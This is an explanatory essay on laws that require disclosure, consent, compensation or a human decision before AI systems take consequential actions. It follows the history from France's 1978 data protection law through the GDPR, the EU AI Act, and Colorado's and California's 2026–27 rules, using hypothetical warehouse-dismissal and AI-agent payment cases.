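# Requiring Disclosure, Consent, Compensation or a Human Decision Before AI Takes Consequential Actions

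## The rule and its four conditions

Many laws and bills on artificial intelligence require the operator of an AI system to meet a condition before the system takes or influences an action that seriously affects a person. The operator must tell the person, get their consent, be prepared to pay for harm, or leave the final decision to a human. The technology stays legal, so an employer may still use software to rank its staff if it meets the condition.

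A *consequential action* is an act or decision, by or through an AI system, that seriously affects a person's rights, money, health, work or safety, or that is hard to undo. Examples include firing someone or emptying a bank account, but not recommending a film. The *developer* builds or sells the system, and the *deployer* uses it on or for people. Most of the duties described here fall on the deployer.

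A *disclosure duty* requires the deployer to tell the affected person that it is using AI, and sometimes how. The US Executive Office of the President's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of principles without legal force, expresses this duty as "You should know that an automated system is being used". Disclosure alone does not prevent any use of AI.

A *consent duty* gives the person a say in whether the deployer acts. In the opt-in form, the deployer needs the person's agreement before it acts. In the opt-out form, it may act until the person refuses, and must then honour the refusal. It also matters what the person is agreeing to. The Blueprint's passage on permission concerns the collection and use of data, and someone who lets a company store their data has not agreed to let a machine decide their case.

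A *compensation duty* requires someone, usually the AI's deployer or developer, to pay the affected person for harm the AI causes or simply for its use.

*Human final authority* means that a person with the power to refuse decides before the action takes effect. The opposite is a *solely automated decision*, in which no person meaningfully takes part. Many real arrangements fall between the two, with an employee who signs whatever the machine produces without examining the matter, which is called *rubber-stamping*. *Meaningful human review* requires a reviewer with the authority, time, training and information to reach a different result.

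### A dismissal and a payment

In a hypothetical warehouse, software counts the items each worker scans per hour. One worker's rate has been low for three weeks, and the system marks her for dismissal. Her scanner was faulty for two of those weeks, but the data doesn't include this.

In a hypothetical case, a baker uses an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks itself, such as buying, sending messages or changing files. The agent has access to the bakery's email and bank account. An invoice for €4,800 arrives, apparently from the flour supplier, with a new account number, and the agent is about to pay it.

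In the warehouse, disclosure means that the employer tells the worker about the monitoring and its role in dismissals, preferably early enough for her to mention the scanner. The baker installed the agent, so he already knows about it. He needs to be told about this particular payment, especially the changed account number.

Consent would let the worker refuse the software's assessment and ask for a manager's instead, though a worker who fears for her job may not feel free to refuse. The baker could approve just this payment, or he could approve all payments under €500 in advance, in which case this invoice would still need his approval.

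Under a compensation duty, the employer would owe the worker her lost wages if the dismissal proved wrong. If the €4,800 went to a fraudster, someone would owe the baker that money, but it is less obvious whether that would be the agent's developer, the firm that runs it, or the bank.

In the warehouse, human final authority requires a manager who can say no and who decides before the worker loses her job. In the bakery, the baker himself has the power to refuse, so his one tap on "approve" supplies both consent and human final authority. In the warehouse, the worker gives consent but the manager makes the final decision. The popular phrase "a human in the loop" doesn't specify which human is involved or whose interests that person represents.

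### Where the rule came from

The rule is older than modern AI. In March 1974 *Le Monde* reported on SAFARI, a French government project to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifier. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that the headline linked the project's name to a hunt for the French, and that after the outcry the government renamed the register and appointed a commission to work publicly.

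That body, the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), found few cases in which computers had actually infringed anyone's liberties, but it worried about the future. Computers had a reputation for never making mistakes. The commission wrote that a computer cannot be surprised by false data or a slanted inference, yet the people using it would generally have an interest in invoking the authority of its results. It also worried that officials who rely on a model whose workings they cannot examine would have only their common sense to set against it, and that power would shift to the specialists who built it. The commission had no objection to computers that inform and prepare a decision, but it thought that handing over the judgment of human situations entirely would be an abdication. It also addressed a use close to the warehouse case, saying that employers should consult works councils,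 the bodies that represent staff, on applying computer criteria to prepare dismissals.

Parliament then extended the government's 1976 draft, which covered only courts and public administration, to private bodies as well (Djeffal 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). A 1977 parliamentary report warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer" and cited "crime coefficients" in the United States, while conceding that human decisions are fallible too.

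The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of what became the 1978 data protection law, restricted courts more than administrative and private decision-makers. No court decision that assessed human behaviour could rest on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their sole basis. A judge could therefore not use a profile even as an aid, while a warehouse manager could if the decision also rested on something else. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results.

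Few countries followed until the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which obliged every member state to legislate. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or otherwise significant effects on them and was based solely on automated evaluation of "certain personal aspects". The first example it lists is performance at work. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) finds two main fears in the drafting record. In 1990 the European Commission argued that people would lose their influence over important decisions if institutions judged them solely by their "data shadow". It later warned that because a machine's output looks objective and beyond dispute, human decision-makers may rely on it too heavily and give up their own responsibility. Researchers now call this *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's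 output even when other information contradicts it.

Article 15 was poorly suited to the Commission's second fear. It applied only to decisions in which no person took a real part, but if people defer to machines, adding a person is a weak protection. Lawmakers also had little experience with fully automated decisions of this kind, which Bygrave thought were still far from widespread as late as 2000.

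The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 replaced the directive and kept the right in Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a Washington think tank, also traces that article to the French law.

### What a drafter has to settle

Anyone who writes such a rule faces at least seven choices, and the first two determine whether it covers the warehouse and the bakery. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024) shows how American states worded their attempts that year, including Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since replaced.

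**Which actions count.** Colorado listed eight fields, including employment, housing, insurance and lending, and covered decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer gets something in those fields, or on its cost or terms. A California bill, AB 2930, had a much longer list, from pay and promotion to voting, and included software that allocates tasks to employees. The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, with no closed list. The warehouse dismissal qualifies under all three. The baker's invoice probably fails Colorado's test, because his own software is spending his money and nobody is granting or denying him a service. A drafter who wants to include agents needs a different criterion, such as the sum at stake or whether anyone can reverse the action.

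Words like "significant" are also hard to interpret. Bygrave argues that an effect must be significantly adverse to count, but that it need not be financial. In some circumstances, he argues, the insult of being judged by a machine might be enough. A decision can also qualify if it changes nothing, such as when no applicant gets the job after a psychometric test.

**How large the AI's part must be.** If the system flags the warehouse worker and a manager then signs the dismissal, the proposed wordings lead to different results.

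| Wording | Where it appears | What it requires | The marked worker, with a manager's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | 1995 Directive, on Bygrave's reading | No person actively exercises real influence on the outcome | Covered only if the manager did not actively assess the result |
| "Controlling factor" | Virginia bill HB 747 | The bill has no definition | Uncertain |
| "Key factor" | Draft rules of California's privacy agency | For example, a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor | Covered if the manager relied mainly on the score |
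| "Substantial factor" | Colorado's 2024 act | AI output that assists in the decision and can alter its outcome | Covered |

Exemptions can undo a broad definition. Virginia's bill exempted systems that perform "a preparatory task to an assessment", and a warehouse might well describe its monitoring software in those words. AB 2930 became broader as it was amended. Its February 2024 version used the undefined term "controlling factor", but by July the bill used "substantial factor", which it defined as any element capable of altering the outcome.

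**Before or after.** Colorado required notice before the decision, with a plain-language description of the system, its purpose and the deployer's contact details. Article 15 could take effect much later. On Bygrave's account, successfully invoking the right only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, and it could then keep them. A later review may still repair the damage from a dismissal. But a bank transfer to a fraudster may become irreversible within an hour, so if the duty begins only after the payment, the baker has little except a claim for money.

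**Who is protected.** Colorado's act covered consumers, and AB 2930 covered any natural person subject to the decision. The baker's position is different because he is a user. The real flour supplier is a third party, who goes unpaid if the agent sends the money elsewhere. Groups can be affected too. The 1975 French commission worried about the inhabitants of a valley that computers might select as the best site for a dangerous factory.

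**Whether the person can waive the protection.** The French law's ban on decisions based solely on automated profiles had no exception for consent, but its ban on storing data about political opinions or union membership did not apply if the person expressly agreed. Djeffal reports that the European Commission ruled out consent as an exception to the limits on automated decisions while the directive was being drafted. The GDPR later allowed explicit consent as an exception. Bygrave points out that Article 15 of the directive required states to grant a right but did not itself forbid anything, so a state could let automated decisions continue until somebody objected. A worker who had never heard of the right would then lose its benefit without having waived it.

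**Who must prove compliance.** A worker who has to prove that the review was a rubber stamp will usually fail, because the employer holds the monitoring logs and knows how long the manager looked at them. The Sénat text put the burden of proof on the organisation in disputes over the accuracy of its records, unless the person had supplied the information or agreed to its being supplied. Extending this burden to human review would require the employer to show what the manager examined.

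Under the 1978 law, anyone who ran automated processing of personal data without the required official publication faced six months to three years in prison, a fine of 2,000 to 200,000 francs, or both. Criminal penalties and fines may deter violations, but unlike damages, reinstatement or a refund, they do nothing for the person who has lost a job.

A drafter who uses more than one of the four conditions must also decide how to combine them. *Resolution 604* (2023), from the American Bar Association, the main association of US lawyers, urges companies and legislators to follow guidelines that call for all three of human authority over AI systems, accountability for the harm they cause, and transparency. It has no consent condition, and it exempts those who took reasonable measures against the harm from accountability. Its transparency consists largely of documenting design decisions, which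 is different from telling a worker that software has assessed her.

Article 15 of the directive, which the legal database Better Regulation reproduces, used "or". It allowed a solely automated decision in connection with a contract if the person's request for the contract had succeeded, *or* if suitable measures safeguarded their interests. A bank could approve a loan by computer without safeguards, but needed them to refuse one. If a law joined all four conditions with "or", the warehouse would only have to give the worker a notice before dismissing her. If it joined them with "and", the warehouse would also need her agreement and a manager's decision, and would have to pay for any harm.

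## Legal theory: what each condition protects

Disclosure gives the affected person knowledge, consent gives them a veto, compensation gives them money, and the fourth condition gives them a human who decides. These are poor substitutes for one another, but a law that joins the four conditions with "or" treats them as substitutes. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) provides terms for most of these differences, though it was written about land, accidents and pollution.

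### Three ways to protect an entitlement

When two people's interests conflict, the state must first decide who prevails. If one neighbour wants to make noise and the other wants silence, and the state doesn't choose between them, the stronger neighbour wins. Calabresi and Melamed call the right to prevail an *entitlement*. The state must then decide how to protect the entitlement and whether its holder may sell it.

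Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent, provided they pay a value that a court or another public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under a rule of *inalienability*, the holder can't sell the entitlement, even to a willing buyer. One house can fall under all three rules: the owner can turn down a private buyer, the government can take the house at an official price, and a sale is void if the owner was drunk when he agreed.

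Calabresi and Melamed explain why property rules aren't enough by imagining 1,000 owners of small parcels of land that a neighbouring town wants for a park. The town's 100,000 citizens would pay $100 each, or $10 million in total, and the owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million. Everyone could gain from a sale, but it may fail because owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land at an officially set price. But an owner with a sentimental attachment to the land may get less than it is worth to him. Accidents provide a simpler reason for liability rules, since a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone the car might injure.

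Inalienability needs a different justification because it blocks deals that both sides want. A deal may harm third parties, as when a landowner sells to a polluter, and some of these harms have no acceptable price. People may also want to limit their own future choices, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, or they may choose so badly that others think they need protection. Calabresi and Melamed also count milder rules as inalienability, such as preconditions for a valid sale.

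### Where the scheme fits AI decisions

Suppose the law entitles a loan applicant not to have a machine decide her case. A consent duty protects this entitlement with a property rule, since the lender can use its software only if she agrees. A compensation duty protects it with a liability rule, since the lender can use the software without her agreement but must pay what a tribunal orders. If she has a right to a human decision that she cannot waive, her entitlement is inalienable. The GDPR makes an exception for explicit consent, so its protection is partly a property rule, unlike that of the French law of 1978.

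Disclosure is none of the three, because an applicant who reads that software will assess her gains no power to stop it. If the lender's only duty is to disclose, the law has in effect given the lender the entitlement. A notice matters more when the law makes it part of a consent duty, because the applicant's sale of her entitlement is then valid only if she has received the notice.

The scheme fits less well where people have a right to refuse but can't realistically use it. A job applicant who rejects software screening usually loses the chance of the job, and if every employer in the field screens the same way, she has nowhere else to apply. Cofone, in *Beyond Data Ownership*, finds the same weakness in proposals to give people property rights over their personal data, because companies know more than the people they deal with and have more bargaining power. Cofone also points to moral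 hazard, since a company whose only duty is to obtain consent has little reason to prevent harm afterwards. Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, argues that rights such as deleting one's data or withdrawing consent protect people because companies can't make them bargain those rights away.

The baker from the earlier example is in a much better position because refusing a payment takes him only a moment, the money is his own, and he knows who supplies his flour. Consent therefore works better for agents that act for their users than for decisions about applicants or employees. But the baker's consent doesn't bind third parties such as the real flour supplier.

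Compensation is an imperfect liability rule for another reason. A true liability rule would pay every applicant for losing a human decision, even those the software assessed correctly, whereas a duty to pay for harm covers only people who can show a loss. The dismissed warehouse worker can point to her lost wages, but a tribunal would struggle to price the insult of being judged by a machine.

Human final authority also requires more than a ban on selling. A court can stop people from selling themselves into slavery by refusing to enforce the contract, but that remedy can't provide an attentive loan officer. Somebody has to hire the officer, who may do the work badly.

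### What "or" and "and" cost a lender

A hypothetical lender's software decides 10,000 loan applications a year. It wrongly refuses 400 people, each of whom loses €1,000 on average, perhaps by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. These figures and all the others in the example are invented:

- A notice costs €0.50.
- Asking for consent and recording the answer costs €4. Another 500 manual assessments, for the applicants who refuse, cost €30 each and are no more accurate than the software.
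- A quarter of the wrongly refused applicants claim compensation. Each claim costs the lender €1,000 plus €200 in handling.
- A loan officer's review costs €15 per decision. It corrects 100 of the 400 wrongful refusals and creates no new errors, which is a generous assumption.

| Duty | Cost to the lender per year | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | €5,000 | 400 |
| Consent alone | €55,000 | 400 |
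| Compensation alone | €120,000 | 400 |
| Human final authority alone | €150,000 | 300 |
| Any one of the four ("or") | €5,000, because the lender chooses disclosure | 400 |
| All four ("and") | €300,000, with 75 claims instead of 100 | 300 |

If the law requires any one of the four conditions, the lender sends notices and changes nothing else. If it requires all four, the lender pays €30 per application, or €300,000 in total, and 300 people still don't get loans they should have had. Applicants receive €75,000 of that total in compensation. The other €225,000 pays for work that prevents €100,000 in losses. On these numbers, accuracy alone can't justify imposing all four conditions, so their supporters would have to argue that a human decision has some further value.

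The table doesn't show how the lender might respond. Suppose better software costing €50,000 a year would halve its wrongful refusals. A duty only to send notices or obtain consent gives the lender no legal reason to buy it. Under a compensation duty, the software would prevent 50 claims and save €60,000, so it is worth buying. This follows Calabresi and Melamed's principle that costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. But if only one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants claims, the saving falls to €24,000 and the lender keeps its old software. People who don't know that software refused them are less likely to claim, so a €0.50 notice could determine whether the compensation duty reduces errors.

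With disclosure and compensation together, the lender would spend €115,000, including the software improvement, and wrongly refuse 200 people. That is fewer errors than under all four conditions, at less than half the cost. Under all four, the loan officer's review already prevents some of the claims, so the software improvement would save at most €45,000 and the lender wouldn't buy it. Different numbers would give a different ranking, but a drafter can also require just two or three of the conditions, and some pairs reinforce each other. Cofone proposes one such pair for privacy law, combining consent requirements with a right to sue for privacy harm.

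### What a human decision is for

Human final authority was the most expensive single condition for the lender, so it matters what people expect from it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who require a human rarely specify what that person should accomplish. The paper lists nine possible roles: corrective, resilience, justificatory, dignitary, accountability, stand-in, friction, "warm body" and interface.

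Some of these roles do little for the person affected by the decision. A "warm body" is there to preserve the reviewer's own job. A stand-in is there to show that something has been done about automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this purpose. People in an interface role link the system to its users, and those in a resilience role take over when it breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. The other five roles correspond to the usual arguments for a right to a human decision.

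Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests such arguments and finds that none supports a general right. Huq asks what could justify creating the right at all, and leaves aside whether a property rule or a liability rule should protect it. The article covers decisions by American government bodies on matters such as bail and welfare, so its conclusions apply only partly to a warehouse or a private lender.

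**Accuracy.** A reviewer may catch a plain mistake, such as the faulty scanner, or correct for bias. They may also adapt a sound general recommendation to an unusual case. For example, a medical system might assume that blood transfusions are available when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Crootof and colleagues describe Michigan's MIDAS system as a warning against leaving humans out of decisions. It accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is still a very high error rate. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review.

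Huq looks at the total number of errors. A reviewer who corrects a mistake about one applicant may overturn correct decisions about others, and Huq cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. Huq also notes that differences between judges' sentences rose sharply after 2005, when the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, advisory. This is weaker evidence, because sentences can diverge without becoming less accurate, and Huq concedes that disparities alone don't prove a flaw. But the broader objection is sound, because whether a reviewer reduces errors depends on the reviewer and the machine. Accuracy therefore can't justify requiring a human decision in every case.

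**A chance to be heard.** The warehouse worker wants to tell someone about her scanner. Huq gives the similar case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only when one person investigated. But Huq argues that people with weak cases will appeal too, and that wealth or education may predict who appeals more accurately than the merits of the case do. Huq also argues that new considerations can't change the outcome if the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, and that better data would help everyone rather than only the person whose file is reviewed.

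The point about fixed rules doesn't settle the warehouse case. Even a rule that dismisses everyone below a certain scanning rate needs each worker's correct rate, and the worker is the person most likely to know that her recorded rate is wrong. Her complaint may also show the employer that it needs better data. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to systemic regulation. That right could give her a hearing without requiring a human to make every initial decision.

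**Dignity.** The strong version of the dignity argument is that a machine's judgment treats a person as an object, however accurate it is. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as considering individual circumstances or letting someone object. Huq questions whether people find human judgment more respectful. In a crowded welfare office, a claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her, so she might prefer a machine. This undermines the assumption that human decisions are always more dignified, but it doesn't help a claimant who wants a human.

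A related purpose of requiring a human decision is that a human can explain a refusal in terms the applicant can challenge. But a loan officer who doesn't know why the software refused an applicant can only make up an explanation afterwards. Huq adds that governments often act without giving reasons, and that a system's designers have already built their reasons into it. Those reasons are of limited use to an applicant who never sees them.

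**Someone to hold responsible.** Someone who meaningfully reviews a decision can fairly take responsibility for the result. A reviewer who can't review it meaningfully may become what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for something they couldn't control. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another ship after its crew lost track of which station controlled the steering. The on-screen notice was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences. A badly designed review requirement could similarly shift blame from the company that chose the software to the warehouse manager, which could also weaken a compensation duty.

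**Delay.** Human slowness can be useful in itself. Regulators could slow high-frequency trading, for instance, by requiring a person to approve each trade. A pause before an irreversible transfer may help the baker more than any expertise he brings to it. The same pause could harm the loan applicant, who may need her money this week. Huq accepts that a human role can restrain the use of dangerous powers, such as lethal drones, but he sees this as a reason to require humans in particular activities rather than to give every affected individual a right to a human decision.

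Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" and would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgment or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Huq based these technical limits on the prediction tools of 2020, so they may need revising, but the argument about total errors doesn't depend on them. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to Huq in The Regulatory Review, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time.

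Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is even more critical of Article 22 of the GDPR: the right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. But Adam-Prassl wants to move human involvement, not remove it, placing it before, after and above the individual decision. In the warehouse, that could mean negotiating the dismissal criteria with staff beforehand and giving workers an effective way to contest the result.

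### A duty to automate

A rule that gives a person the final decision may cause harm if a machine makes fewer serious mistakes than the person. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) objects that lawmakers have written hundreds of proposals to restrict AI and almost none that require it where it performs better. Lobel argues for a right to demand AI and a duty to use it when it outperforms people, and for a ban on human intervention in some circumstances. Lawmakers would compare AI with people on performance, access, opacity, the ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability.

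Aviation rules already require automation in some cases, allowing aircraft to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control. By contrast, a 2023 California bill would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed it. Its supporters presented it as both a safety measure and protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Lobel thinks lawmakers should consider safety and job protection separately, because a driver who is there to preserve a job doesn't necessarily make the truck safer.

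This argument is strong where people agree on the goal and can measure it, as when an aircraft has to hold its altitude. The warehouse case is harder, because people can agree on a worker's scanning rate and still disagree about whether dismissal is right. Lending falls in between, because the lender can see who repaid but never learns whether the people it refused would have. Solove and Matsumi (2023) object more broadly, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, that the case for replacing flawed humans overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. A test showing that the machine is more consistent is therefore not enough to justify a duty to automate.

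Lobel also opposes a general right to know that AI made a decision. In experiments, patients gave up better health care to have a human decide, and Lobel worries that legal rules may reinforce this fear of AI. On this view, a disclosure duty can lead people to make worse choices.

### Disclosure and consent as half measures

The opposite complaint is that disclosure does too little. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues call a policy a "half measure" if it isn't forceful or decisive enough to deal with AI's risks. They count transparency and individual control as half measures, along with voluntary codes of ethics and technical fixes such as reducing bias.

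Hartzog and colleagues criticise transparency on the grounds that seeing how a system works doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Drawing on Ananny and Crawford, they add that individuals have to find and interpret the disclosed information themselves, and that a company can bury damaging facts under a mass of harmless ones. Consent has similar problems. Companies design the choices, can steer people towards "I agree", and may leave them no real alternative to using the system. Hartzog and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should protect people regardless of what they choose. They favour duties of loyalty and care, rules on design, bans on the most dangerous systems, and a right for individuals to sue. The right to sue is close to a compensation duty, so their criticism doesn't apply equally to all four conditions.

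They also object to the political effect of half measures. A notice requirement can make lawmakers and the public think they have dealt with a problem while the company carries on as before, like the lender under the "or" rule.

The best reply is that other duties depend on disclosure. The loan applicant can't contest a software error or claim compensation for it if she doesn't know that software was involved. Hartzog and colleagues largely accept this. They call transparency "foundational and stackable" and object to laws that stop there. They also note that several major proposals combine notice with impact assessments, opt-out rights or a duty of care, and see these as groundwork for full measures. The remaining disagreement is about politics, specifically whether a legislature that passes a disclosure duty will add stronger duties later or treat the matter as finished.

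## Legal texts on disclosure and consent

Hartzog and colleagues called transparency "stackable", meaning that stronger duties can be added to it. Colorado's 2024 act combined notices with duties on deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' impact. The legislature repealed the act before it took effect, and the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, keeps the notices but drops those two duties.

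How much a notice helps depends on what it contains. The warehouse employer can tell the worker that it uses AI to rate staff, how the rating counted towards her dismissal, or how she can object. If she learns only that the company uses AI, she has no particular reason to think of her scanner. She will probably think of it at once if she is told that her scanning rate over three weeks decided her dismissal, but she also needs to know whom to tell.

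| Law | That the deployer uses AI | How the AI counted | How to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's act, from 1 January 2027 | Before use, and a public posting is enough | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, without a request | Together with the account of the outcome |
| California's privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | Before or when the business collects the data | In general terms beforehand, and for the person's own case on request | In the notice before use |
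| GDPR, in force | When the organisation collects the data, if the decision is solely automated | In general terms beforehand, and for the person's own case on request | The notice must list rights such as access and correction, but not the right to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment | Before use at work | On request | Only a non-binding recital asks deployers to mention the right to an explanation |

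### Colorado: a posting first, a letter later

Before software materially influences a consequential decision, a Colorado deployer must give "clear and conspicuous" notice that it uses such software and explain how to get more information. The deployer can meet this duty by posting a prominent public notice near the place or web page where it deals with people. For the warehouse, a poster beside the time clock would probably be enough. The 2024 act required a more detailed notice at this stage.

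The deployer must give a fuller account only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, a dismissal or materially worse terms. Within 30 days of the decision, it must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain the person's rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review. Finally, it must offer a simple way to request further details, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data.

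The act covers employees and job applicants. The duty applies even if a manager signs off on the decision, as long as the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. But the act has large exceptions. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most health-care providers need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. A deployer may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so.

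Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give the deployer 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff to oversee a whole state's employers, landlords and lenders, the attorney general will depend heavily on complaints from people who understood the letters they received.

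The act leaves the letter's exact content to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and was much more demanding than the statute. A deployer would have to give the principal reasons for the outcome, and a reference to "internal standards or policies" would not count. If a score was among the reasons, the deployer would have to disclose it. In one example, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit and has to disclose that software rated the tenant's risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. A deployer that can't explain how its system influenced the decision would be breaking the law.

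### California: more information for fewer people

California's regulations start on the same day and require businesses to disclose more of the information before the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must give notice before or when it collects the data it plans to process. The notice describes which categories of personal information affect the output, how the business uses that output, and what part any human plays. It also explains the right to opt out and how the business would make the decision for someone who opts out. After the decision, people can request the output about them and an account of how the business used it.

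This applies only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a record of its replies to public comments, critics object that companies had used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The agency replies that a reviewer must actually analyse the output, and that a business can't simply declare itself exempt.

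Even if every business obeys that test, the rule requires either disclosure or human involvement, not both. If a manager properly examines the warehouse worker's case, the employer doesn't have to notify her under these regulations, although the manager may never hear about the scanner unless the worker knows to mention it. Colorado requires the notices either way. California's rules also exempt businesses that fall below all the thresholds in its privacy law, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado sets no minimum size.

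California's rules don't cover the baker's invoice either, because paying a flour supplier isn't a significant decision about a consumer. During the state's consultation, one commenter worried that the rules would cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The agency replied that they would do so only if a business used the agent to make such a decision.

### Europe: early notice and an explanation on request

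The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those for monitoring performance and for decisions on promotion or dismissal. Deployers must also inform other people, such as loan applicants, when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

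These duties were due to start in August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, the date that applies to employment and credit, and to August 2028 for some other systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably can't rely on it before then either.

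Until then, Europeans can rely on the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had concluded that she couldn't afford it. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment adequately. When the authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to act, she went to court again in Vienna, and the court there referred the case to the Court of Justice.

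The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The warehouse worker, for example, could be told that the system would not have marked her for dismissal if it had recorded another 20 items an hour. She could then compare that with what she knows about the faulty scanner.

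The Court also held that a firm claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A national law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In Colorado the deployer decides what to withhold, and the person learns only that something was withheld. Since the deployer has an obvious interest in secrecy, the European procedure protects the person better, although it may take years, as it did here.

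### What reaches the warehouse worker, and when

Suppose a Colorado warehouse dismisses the worker on 1 March 2027, after its software recommended it and a manager approved. The employer must have posted its notice by then, and must send her the account of the decision by 31 March. If the letter followed the August draft's example about a refused promotion, it would say that an automated system recommended dismissal, that a manager reviewed the recommendation, and that the principal reason was her scanning rate over three weeks.

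She could then ask the employer to correct her data, but the act excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from correction. The employer might call her scanning rate a score. She could answer that the number of items she handled is a fact and that the scanner recorded it wrongly. Her argument seems stronger, but the act doesn't settle the question.

She could also ask for a human review, for which the August draft allowed 45 days. If the letter comes on the last permitted day and she replies at once, the result might not arrive until 15 May, eleven weeks after she lost her job. The draft required deployers to suspend the outcome during a review "where possible", but a dismissal may have taken effect long before the letter arrives.

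If the warehouse is in the EU and dismisses her on 1 March 2028, the employer must already have told her and her representatives about the system before it began using it on her. That gives a union or works council time to ask what happens when a scanner breaks. After the dismissal, the AI Act doesn't oblige the employer to send her anything. She has to know to request an explanation under Article 86, which sets no deadline for the answer. Under the GDPR she can also request her data, including the scan counts, and the employer must normally reply within a month. National employment law may add further duties. In Germany, for example, an employer must consult the works council, if there is one, before any dismissal.

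So the Colorado worker doesn't have to ask for the reasons, but the European worker is more likely to hear about the system before it harms her. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is stricter on timing. If an app-based delivery company closes a courier's account with the help of an automated system, it must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. Meeting this deadline would be no harder for an ordinary employer, such as a warehouse operator, which has to know its reasons on the day of the dismissal anyway.

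### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

Business groups objected to almost every addition the August draft made to the statute. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) opposes sending each letter by two methods, such as email and post, because large employers reject thousands of applicants. Crenshaw also argues that the statute requires only a plain-language description at first, with further detail on request, and that the duty to give accurate reasons would in practice prohibit any system whose individual results nobody can explain. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, wants less prescriptive notice requirements that fit with existing federal law on credit and benefits.

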